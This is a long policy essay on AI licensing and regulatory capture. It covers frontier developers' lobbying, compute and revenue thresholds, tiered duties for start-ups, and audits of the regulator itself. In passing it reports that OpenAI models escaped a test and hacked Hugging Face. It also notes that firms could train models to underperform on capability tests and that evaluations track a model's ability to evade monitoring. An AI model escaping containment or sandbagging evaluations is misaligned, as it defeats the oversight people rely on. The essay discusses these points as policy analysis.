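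The accusation that licensing favours the largest AI firms became common in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating an agency to license models above a certain level of capability. He also said that the rules should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun had a stake in the dispute too, because Meta was giving away its models' weights and a licensing requirement could have stopped it. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators.

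The dispute grew in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. President Trump rejected calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, used Stigler's example of the airlines. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that large companies don't need to capture rules they created themselves. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for opposing regulation but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

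Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports a similar warning from Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir and has invested in Anthropic. He thinks the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI support could create an oligopoly, a market that a few firms dominate. His warning carries some weight because he could profit from rules that protected Anthropic from competition.

In December, after Axios described the companies as "begging" for limits, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that they might just want to block new competitors. This is possible, but a company can benefit from a rule it sought for other reasons. The companies' lobbying, especially in private, is better evidence of their motives than whether they benefit.

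### What the firms lobbied for

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe did not match Altman's proposal to the Senate. In June 2023, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the EU in 2022 to weaken parts of the AI Act, arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he withdrew the remark within days. In 2025, he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

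California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety plans and outside audits for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement and, after amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year, Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53, while OpenAI urged California to let companies comply by following federal or European rules.

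The largest developers' opposition to SB 1047 is weaker evidence against Stigler's theory than it seems. The bill exempted models that were cheaper to train, so it would have done little to keep small entrants out, and a company that wanted such a barrier had no reason to support it. But if the largest developers had mainly wanted strict rules for everyone, they could have asked California to extend the bill to smaller firms. Instead, they argued for leaving regulation to the federal government, which had no comparable law.

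OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) supports yearly independent audits of large developers and a mandatory government test before the most capable models go on sale. The testers could recommend changes but not block a release. If they missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The US testing centre has so little money that it could often miss these deadlines, although OpenAI wants Congress to increase its budget. OpenAI also says regulation should not lock in the industry's present structure.

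This plan closely matches what the profit-seeking incumbent in the earlier example would want. OpenAI would accept audits, which a large firm can easily afford, but not an official who could keep its product off the market. OpenAI might also have chosen the plan because it distrusts the government. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that lab leaders want rules but fear the regulator, since the president can now dismiss the head of almost any federal agency.

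Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, also provides little support for the entry-barrier theory. It would require outside evaluators to examine developers, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the evaluators would need no licence and would not have to meet set standards. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Such audits would put very little burden on an entrant.

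The draft would also have made dangerous models hard to stop. To block a model, the government would have had to convince a federal court that it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, but the draft did not mention the harm from leaving it on the market. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including ones that let states suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

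Anthropic's draft bill would have protected the company from the government much more than from new competitors. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court order requirement by saying that officials could abuse a power to halt models. He also said that the risk thresholds came from California law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that after safety advocates objected, Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws.

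### Limits on how capable AI may become

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that developers agree on limits to AI's capabilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

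This proposal does not fit the entry-barrier theory well either. The most advanced developer would reach a shared limit first and have to wait while others caught up. The limit could still benefit the existing firms as a group, because they could spend less on outdoing one another. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, careful companies fall behind, and says that pausing some training in September had "a real competitive cost".

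The choice of measurement could also favour some firms over others. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

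凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan added that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry greater risks.

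Kaplan would also track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are sensible additions, but every developer benefits from a measure that restricts its competitors first. Before adopting a limit, the agency should calculate how it would affect each firm's recent models, as Kaplan did with OpenAI's.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow improvements to competing products, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on public statements and press reports rather than internal documents, and does not claim that the companies' safety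 concerns are fake.

Amodei had written that certain safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the US government. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that asking about a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk. The companies had not answered the accusations when Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) appeared the next day. Their earlier statements suggest they will likely argue that they were discussing safety openly and had asked for government involvement.

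The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. The Supreme Court established in the 1960s that US antitrust law generally protects such lobbying, even when a company aims to hurt its competitors. Antitrust law could punish a private agreement to slow down, but it would rarely stop developers from lobbying for a licence that kept entrants out. The agency would have to make sure that its licensing rules did not do so.

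### How to tell the motives apart

Many experts think that firms mainly want weak rules or none, and this was also the greater fear among the people Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024. A third possibility is that some developers are genuinely worried about the dangers and would accept rules that cost them money. All three motives can lead a company to call for "regulation", so its general statements do little to show which motive it has. Its response to specific changes in a draft rule should be more revealing.

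| Change to a draft rule | A firm that wants a barrier | A firm that wants weak rules | A firm worried about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt small firms whose models pose little danger | Opposes it | Has little reason to object | Accepts it |
| Remove a costly report that adds no safety | Opposes it | Supports it | Accepts it |
| Make audits stricter for the largest firms only | Opposes it | Opposes it | Supports it if the audits work |
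| Let the agency stop any dangerous model, including the firm's own | May oppose it, because delays are expensive | Opposes it | Supports it, with protection against abuse |

The first two changes are the most useful for telling whether a company wants a barrier to entry or weak rules. The agency could publish two drafts, one with an exemption for small firms and one without, and ask every developer to comment on both. A company could hide its preference by letting a trade association comment instead, so the agency should also review trade associations' comments.

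The evidence so far suggests that the companies lobby more to keep rules weak than to create a barrier to entry. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to limit the government's power to stop a model. OpenAI also wanted to confine mandatory testing to the most capable models, which would spare most entrants. But a desire for weak rules doesn't explain why Anthropic endorsed SB 53, or why Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures even though he acknowledged that they would help competitors (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

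Licensing can also create a barrier to entry even if incumbents don't want one. Gadinis argues that the EU's AI Act copied companies' existing internal rules almost unchanged. If the agency did the same, an incumbent that already had the required staff and records might spend $1 million a year on the rest, while an entrant would pay the full $10 million.

### What happened in other industries

The EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, is a useful test because it applied to large and small firms at once. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration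 among suppliers rose by 17% and Google and Facebook gained share.

By the end of 2018, the overall use of suppliers and their concentration had returned to earlier levels, although the effect continued in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. In the study, websites chose which suppliers to drop, and may have favoured large ones because they seemed legally safer. The $10 million example leaves out this possible cause. A hospital or bank might similarly choose a famous AI developer over a licensed entrant, even if both had passed the same tests.

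*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many apps have hardly any users, so these figures are better evidence of how many developers stayed in the market than of how much business the largest ones gained.

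Drug approval is closer to an AI licence because a regulator has to approve each product. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) found that US drug rules greatly reduced the research productivity of small companies but had only a modest effect on large ones, which also gained sales because they faced less competition. Critics of AI licensing predict the same pattern. But the drug rules also require companies to prove that their drugs work, and few people would give up that protection to help small drug companies.

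None of these industries had an obstacle to entry as large as the cost of training a frontier model. A small team can write an app in a few months, but a firm that spends $1 billion on training would add only 1% to that cost by buying a $10 million licence. Entrants can also raise large sums before they have any revenue. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI staff, raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had released a product. For such a company, the cost of a licence as a share of revenue is a misleading measure of the burden, and computing power is a far bigger barrier.

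Licensing would be a bigger barrier if training became cheaper. If better methods cut the cost of training a comparable model from $1 billion to $50 million, a licence costing $10 million would go from 1% of the training cost to 20%. Licensing could also exclude companies that adapt existing models for a particular use, if the agency applied the full rules to them. The agency could reduce this risk by scaling duties to a firm's size or to the danger its models pose.

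### Checking a rule that its supporters would profit from

When a developer gains from a rule, there is good reason to check whether each expensive requirement makes people safer. But the gain does not show that the rule is bad or that the industry has captured the agency.

Suppose a large developer asks the agency to require a $10 million yearly audit from one of four approved firms. The agency plants 100 faults in test models and finds that this audit catches 97 of them, while a $2 million audit by its own inspectors catches 95. For an entrant with $50 million in yearly revenue, the extra $8 million would be 16% of revenue. The agency should probably choose the cheaper audit, unless the faults that only the more expensive one catches could cause a catastrophe.

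If the cheaper audit caught only 60 faults, the agency should require the expensive one for dangerous models, even though this would benefit the developer that proposed it. The agency could then help entrants in another way, such as by paying part of the cost. Rejecting the audit because a large company wanted it would leave the public exposed to faults the agency knew how to find.

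## Scaling obligations to size and risk so that new firms can enter

The agency could require less of new firms from the start, instead of refunding part of their costs. Under tiered obligations, a developer's duties grow with its size or the risk of its models. Each tier needs a trigger, a measurable fact about a firm or model that brings the duties into force. A badly chosen trigger can impose excessive paperwork on a start-up with a harmless product, or exempt a dangerous model because its developer is small.

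### What each trigger catches

| Trigger | What it captures | What it misses | How a firm could stay just below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Expensive models, before training starts | Small models that learned from larger ones, or that think for longer in use | Stop training just short of the limit, or leave some computation out of the count |
| Measured capability | The danger itself | Abilities that nobody tested | Train the model to do badly on the test |
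| Revenue | Firms that can afford the duties | Rich laboratories with nothing on sale | Delay invoices, or sell through a separate company |
| Research spending | Large laboratories, even without a product | Cheap but dangerous models | Have a partner pay for the computing |
| Number of users | Models whose faults would reach many people | Models that stay inside a firm, and downloaded copies | Sell through resellers and count only registered accounts |

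Laws aimed at the most capable models usually rely on a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The developer knows how much computation it will use before training starts, and an inspector can compare that figure with records of chip use. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 28 million chip-hours and costs about $83 million. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $8 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

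It is hard to decide which operations to count. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by policy analyst Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), lists several open questions, including whether to count the computation that produced artificial training data. A developer could use 3 × 10²⁵ operations to write practice problems with one model and 8 × 10²⁵ to train another model on them. The total is above the 10²⁶ threshold, but the new model falls below it if the rule ignores the operations used to write the problems.

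A capability trigger avoids this problem but, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, gives developers a reason not to look for capabilities that would bring them new duties. The agency itself therefore has to run the test that decides whether those duties apply.

Firms can also dispute user counts. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The fashion retailer Zalando argued in court that many of its visitors should not count, and lost in 2025.

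### The thresholds in late 2026

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Size of firm | No minimum | Most duties need revenue above $500 million a year | Most duties need revenue above $500 million a year |
| Can officials cover a model below the compute threshold? | Yes, if it is capable enough | No | No |
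| Start | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The EU's compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold based on their capabilities. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials with little time their only clear cutoff.

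California requires a developer that trains a model above the compute threshold to publish basic information even if it has no revenue, as Lawfare explains. When the law passed, outside analysts thought only a few models had crossed that threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Legislators had narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to make certain adjustments by regulation. The higher threshold spared medium-sized firms, but dropping the audits helped the largest developers.

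A California state department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature (Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025)). It must consider whether a firm can tell that the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify this (Goodwin 2025). These are good criteria for the international agency as well, because a threshold that only the developer can calculate is easy to dodge.

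The dispute over coverage continues. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still lists it among the choices California faces in carrying out SB 53. In August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

New York's original act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them, meaning trained on their outputs, at a computing cost above $5 million (JD Supra). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that in 2026 the state adopted California's revenue threshold instead and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The definitions in the New York State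 Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) include affiliates' revenue and count later fine-tuning towards a model's computation, but no longer mention distillation.

In late October, two New York legislators proposed a further change, a bill that would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years. The bill is meant to reach rich companies that have not yet released a product (StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026)). Measuring over three years also makes it harder for a company to escape coverage by moving an expense from December to January.

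A low compute threshold has critics too. Anthropic's draft federal bill used 10²⁵ operations, and David Sacks objected that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). As a venture capitalist he may have an interest in where the threshold is set, but he is probably right, since a training run of that size costs $8 million. How much that matters depends on the duties, because filling in a form costs a start-up little but a yearly audit could be a serious expense.

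### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base obligations on characteristics of the firm. Their sample law covers any firm that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research last year or plans to do so this year. They leave open what these firms would have to do, which could range from publishing information to undergoing the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

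The first argument for regulating firms rather than models is that models are hard to regulate individually. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, gained much of its ability from training on practice problems and from reasoning for longer before it answered. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A law aimed at models also has to define when an updated model counts as a new one, whereas a law aimed at firms can simply require them to report regularly on new dangerous abilities in any of their models.

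Some dangers also come from a developer's operations or from models working together, rather than from any single model. A spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the systems that monitor a developer's models. A highly autonomous model with no dangerous biological knowledge could work with a weaker model that has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose failures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

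A firm could split its research among several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that a sham would be easy to notice. Their argument is convincing for a subsidiary but less so for a nominally independent partner.

They take a second objection more seriously. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for the biggest spenders won't cover those models. They admit they have no very good answer, though they think the biggest developers would still need special rules.

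A third problem is that staff who supervise the same six firms year after year may adopt the firms' views. In 2009, the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at its request and found its staff too deferential to the banks they supervised. This risk is another reason to rotate inspectors between developers. Ball now works at OpenAI, according to Ziosi, although his proposal would impose duties on OpenAI, not remove any.

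### Why an exemption for small firms fails

A model's danger does not depend on its maker's revenue. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. The run used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold, yet V3 came close to the best American models of the time.

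*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that any expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. Cheaper chips push more small firms over a fixed compute threshold, while better training methods let dangerous models stay under it. Raising the threshold would spare more small firms but also miss more dangerous models.

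Distillation lets a small firm avoid much of the expense of training a model from scratch. New York's original clause would have covered a start-up that spent $6 million distilling a frontier model, but the current law does not if the start-up's own training stays below 10²⁶ operations.

Computation at run time weakens the link further. Imagine a small model that completes a certain cyberattack in 2% of attempts. If an attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, and each one is independent, 200 attempts succeed at least once with probability

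1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

Nobody has trained the model any further, so its count of training operations is unchanged.

One response is to combine several triggers in a single score. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, multiplies a model's effective training computation by ratings of its autonomy and reach, both from 0 to 1. A model trained with 10²⁶ effective operations, with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.1, would score 5 × 10²⁴. This is a reasonable way to set routine duties, but a biological model with ten users would score very low even if one of them wanted to start an epidemic. Mehta would therefore tighten controls immediately after a dangerous result on a capability test, regardless of the slower measures.

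The agency should adopt this override, but it cannot give every model an eight-week test. It could require a short screening test before release for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and for any model distilled from a frontier model. Only models with worrying results would get the full test. If the agency screened 100 models a year at $100,000 each, and eight needed a full test with $2 million of computing each, it would spend $26 million. The nearly $39 million left after its testing budget would cover this, but its testers would have 28 full tests to run instead of 20.

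Some firms will deny that they distilled another developer's model. Frontier developers can often spot a customer who buys outputs in bulk, but they also have a motive to accuse competitors. The agency should treat a developer's report of distillation as a reason to screen the accused firm's model, but never as a reason to hold back its release.

The screening test must come before release if the developer plans to publish the weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards. The test will still miss some dangerous models, but an exemption based on size alone would let through every dangerous model from a small firm.

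### Protections for entrants

Fees are the simplest cost to scale. New York will charge its AI office's expenses only to large frontier developers, in proportionate shares (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) waives its fee of more than $4 million for a small company's first drug application. The FDA counts affiliates' employees when deciding whether a company is small, and the international AI agency should do the same.

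Free testing tools such as Inspect help new firms only if they have computers to run them on. California's law set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Brookings describes as a way to widen access beyond the largest firms. CalCompute is too new for anyone to know whether it helps entrants. Meanwhile, the agency could give small developers vouchers for time on public supercomputers. It should also keep incumbents from writing the only version of a tool that everyone must use.

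An open-ended review hurts an entrant with one product more than a company with ten, so the agency needs fixed deadlines. But deadlines may lead reviewers to rush approvals. The FDA aims to decide most standard drug applications within ten months of accepting them. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data. If the agency misses a deadline, it should refund the fee and explain the delay publicly. Approving a model automatically at that point would be safe only if the model had already passed the screening test.

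Vague criteria can keep entrants out without any formal ban. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out by asking whether "public convenience and necessity" required them. The agency should never ask whether the market needs another developer. It should publish its pass marks and past decisions and keep only the test questions secret.

If the agency accepts tests done elsewhere, new firms do not have to pay for the same test twice. Under an OECD agreement dating from 1981, countries accept one another's chemical safety studies if the laboratories followed common standards. California already has a similar arrangement for incident reports. A developer can follow designated outside rules instead of the state's, but breaking them then counts as breaking California's law (Morrison Foerster (2025)). To stop firms from choosing the most lenient tester, the agency should accept results only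 from institutes that have found the faults the agency planted in sample models.

Supervised trial schemes let a firm serve a limited number of customers while a regulator watches. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15% more capital after joining, though the regulator had picked promising firms. An AI start-up could similarly offer a model to 500 known customers for three months. The scheme could not include models with downloadable weights, because users would keep the weights after the trial.

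A refused applicant needs an affordable appeal. New York requires notice and a hearing before its AI office imposes a penalty for failing to register. At the European Chemicals Agency, an appeal suspends the decision until the appeal board rules. The same rule would be dangerous for AI, because a large developer could keep a harmful model on sale for months by appealing. The international AI agency's refusals should stay in force during an appeal, but an independent panel should rule within 30 days and charge small firms nothing.

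Finally, incumbents should not judge their competitors' applications. In North Carolina, practising dentists held six of the eight seats on the state's dental board, which ordered people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not automatically immune from antitrust law. Mehta would let developers' staff rotate through groups that respond to risk reports, subject to recusal rules. The agency should be stricter about licences and admit developers' staff only as experts at hearings, since an industry of six firms has few disinterested experts.

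### Three developers in three tiers

The costs in the scheme below are invented. Every developer starts in the basic tier. A model moves to the middle tier if its screening result is worrying. A firm enters the top tier if its revenue averages more than $500 million a year over three years, or it spends more than $1 billion on AI research over the same period.

| | University group | Start-up | Large developer |
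|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | None, but a $4 million research budget | $50 million | $20 billion |
| Model | Open weights, 3 × 10²⁴ operations | Distilled from a frontier model for $6 million | Several frontier models |
| Screening result | Nothing worrying | Unusually good at hacking | Not needed |
| Tier | Basic | Middle | Top |
| Duties | Register, take the screening test and report incidents | The same, plus a full test and a licence for this model | A full test and a licence for every frontier model, and a yearly audit of the whole firm |
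| Fee | None | $25,000 | $32 million |
| Its own costs | $20,000 | $500,000 | $10 million |
| Total | 0.5% of its budget | 1.05% of revenue | 0.21% of revenue |

The start-up's fee is 0.05% of its revenue, and the agency pays for the full test from dues and the levy. The large developer's fee is its share of the levy in the earlier funding example. The tiers help the start-up a great deal, since a uniform $10 million licence would have taken 20% of its revenue. But its total cost is still five times as large a share of revenue as the large developer's, because most of that cost is staff time, not the fee.

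If the university's model had worrying results, it would move to the middle tier too. New York exempts accredited universities in the state that do academic AI research (New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026)). The agency could exempt experiments that stay in the laboratory, but not the release of a dangerous model, because a model is no safer when it comes from a university. The group might have to give approved researchers access to the model instead of publishing its weights.

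The large developer could get around the scheme by backing a start-up. Suppose it lends the start-up researchers and $80 million of computing, takes 19% of the shares, and gets the exclusive right to sell the finished model. The start-up has little revenue and has spent less than $1 billion. It may not count as the developer's affiliate, because New York's definition depends on control. If the screening test finds nothing, the model avoids the full test and reaches the market eight weeks sooner. Those eight weeks are worth about $300 million in revenue if the model brings in $2 billion a year.

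The agency could close this gap by treating a start-up as part of the developer if the developer subsidises the start-up's computing or has exclusive rights to its model. The rule should not cover ordinary purchases, because many real entrants rent chips from Google or Amazon. A start-up that pays the normal price and can sell to anyone would stay in its own tier.

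## Auditing the safeguards and acting on breaches

An inspector can find out whether a large developer is behind a start-up by reading its contracts, but it is much harder to tell whether developers influenced the agency's own decisions. A lenient decision may result from capture, an honest mistake, or a treaty that gave the agency too little power, and each needs a different remedy. Retraining testers won't help if a developer bribed them, nor will dismissing them if the treaty never let them see the model.

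### What counts as proof of capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a higher standard of proof than most critics of regulators use. A critic who alleges capture should first say what the public interest requires, precisely enough that someone else could show the account to be wrong. The critic should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Finally, the critic should give evidence that the industry intended this shift and took action that plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

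Critics often allege capture without showing that the industry intended it and acted to bring it about. In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railway commission, because the commission would come to share the railways' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction. They are just as wary of inferring capture from a rule's harm to small firms, since the harm could be a side effect. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, probably the best-documented American case, they consider the proof of the airlines' intent and action incomplete.

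Suppose the AI agency cuts a test from eight weeks to two, and a dangerous model then passes. If the treaty allowed only two weeks, the law was weak. If testers wrongly believed that the short test caught the same faults, they made a mistake. If a developer persuaded them with data it knew to be misleading, that would be evidence of capture. An auditor can distinguish these cases only if the agency has kept the drafts, the data and a record of every meeting.

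Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests measuring the public interest by what the legislature wrote into law. For the agency, this would mean its founding treaty. But developers may have influenced the treaty through their home governments, so an auditor could find the agency faithful to a text that was already captured.

### Signs an auditor can record

Carpenter also complains that there are no agreed warning signs of capture. The agency's auditors could start with four signs, but they would need to check the innocent explanation for each.

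| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency adopts a larger share of developers' amendments than of other people's | Developers know more about what is feasible | Ask reviewers to grade the amendments without knowing who wrote them |
| Large firms get faster decisions than small ones | Small firms send incomplete files | Compare only complete applications for similar models |
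| Findings become milder between the first draft and publication | New evidence arrived | See who contacted the drafters between versions |
| Many staff leave for developers | Developers pay the most for their skills | Compare the leavers' past decisions with their colleagues' |

Suppose the agency adopts 60 of 200 amendments proposed by developers and 20 of 200 proposed by everyone else. If the reviewers consider 57 of the 60 and 19 of the 20 sound, the developers probably succeeded more often because they were better informed. If the reviewers consider only 30 of the 60 sound, the auditor should read the agency's correspondence with the developers.

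Some signs will appear by chance. If an auditor checks four signs for each of six developers, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%,

assuming that the checks are independent. A single sign should therefore start an inquiry rather than settle it. Staff may also learn to avoid the signs, for example by writing a mild first draft so that nobody has to soften it later. Auditors should compare some first drafts with the raw test results.

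### What spot checks can find

Auditors also have to check whether staff and experts have declared their interests honestly. Suppose 5% of declarations are false and an auditor checks 40, drawn at random from a large pool. If she recognises every false declaration she sees, her chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

If she recognises only one false declaration in five, each check has a 1% chance of success, and the chance of catching at least one falls to

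1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%.

She would need about 204 of these weaker checks to get back to 87%.

Many checks in use are the weaker kind. The European Medicines Agency's *2025* (2026), an annual report on independence, describes how staff compared 934 new experts' declarations with their CVs. They found errors in 46 declarations (4.9%), but only 15 of these experts had left out a recent tie to a drug or device company. Ten others had declared something they didn't need to. Like EFSA's checks, this one would miss a job left off both documents. In 2012, the European Parliament asked the medicines agency to verify the contents of declarations, according to HAI Europe's *EU Parliament says no and no again to EMA* (2012).

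The AI agency could do better by requiring each developer to list everyone it pays, including through research grants, and comparing that list with the declarations. If this comparison exposed four of every five false declarations, 40 checks would have an 80% chance of catching at least one. It would still miss money that a developer sent through an undisclosed intermediary.

A random sample is much more likely to catch at least one of several false declarations than to catch a particular one. If the agency samples 40 of 400 declarations, it has only a 10% chance of checking the one from a tester whom a developer is secretly paying. The agency should therefore check every declaration from people who sign licences or choose test questions, and sample the rest at random.

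### The case of D & A Pharma

A European court case shows that a conflict of interest can undermine a decision even if nobody proves bias. In 2018, the French company D & A Pharma applied for approval of Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence. A committee of the European Medicines Agency advised against approval twice, the second time after consulting outside experts, and the European Commission refused it in July 2020. One of the experts was leading a trial of another company's drug for the same condition, and a second was a consultant to two drug companies.

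D & A Pharma sued and lost in 2022, partly because it could not point to anything biased that either expert had said or done. On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that reasoning (*D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA*, 2024). It held that an EU body must offer "sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt" about bias, and that a company does not have to prove actual bias. The company could hardly have done so, because the experts' discussions were confidential. The judges added that any member can sway a group, so it is no defence that the group decided collectively or that the expert did not lead it.

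The judges overturned the lower court's judgment on the conflict-of-interest arguments, but they annulled the drug refusal because the committee had not consulted its standing group of psychiatry experts, as its own guidelines required. It is therefore not quite right to say, as people sometimes do, that a conflict of interest overturned the refusal. The judges did not decide whether the two drugs were rivals, only that the lower court had ruled this out too quickly. But they said that a conflict of interest on such a panel is a serious defect in the procedure, so one would probably have been enough to annul the refusal.

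The judgment had immediate effects. Eight days later, the drug company Eisai announced that the medicines agency had annulled a panel's advice on its Alzheimer's drug Leqembi because of a possible conflict of interest, which delayed approval (Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024)). The agency then tightened its rules. Under the new rules, an expert running a company's drug trial has to stay out of decisions on any drug for the same condition (European Medicines Agency, 2024). The agency's *Handling of competing interests* (2024) explains that restrictions should cover discussions as well as votes. Only four committee or group members had interests that the new rules made incompatible with membership, and all four gave up those interests to stay.

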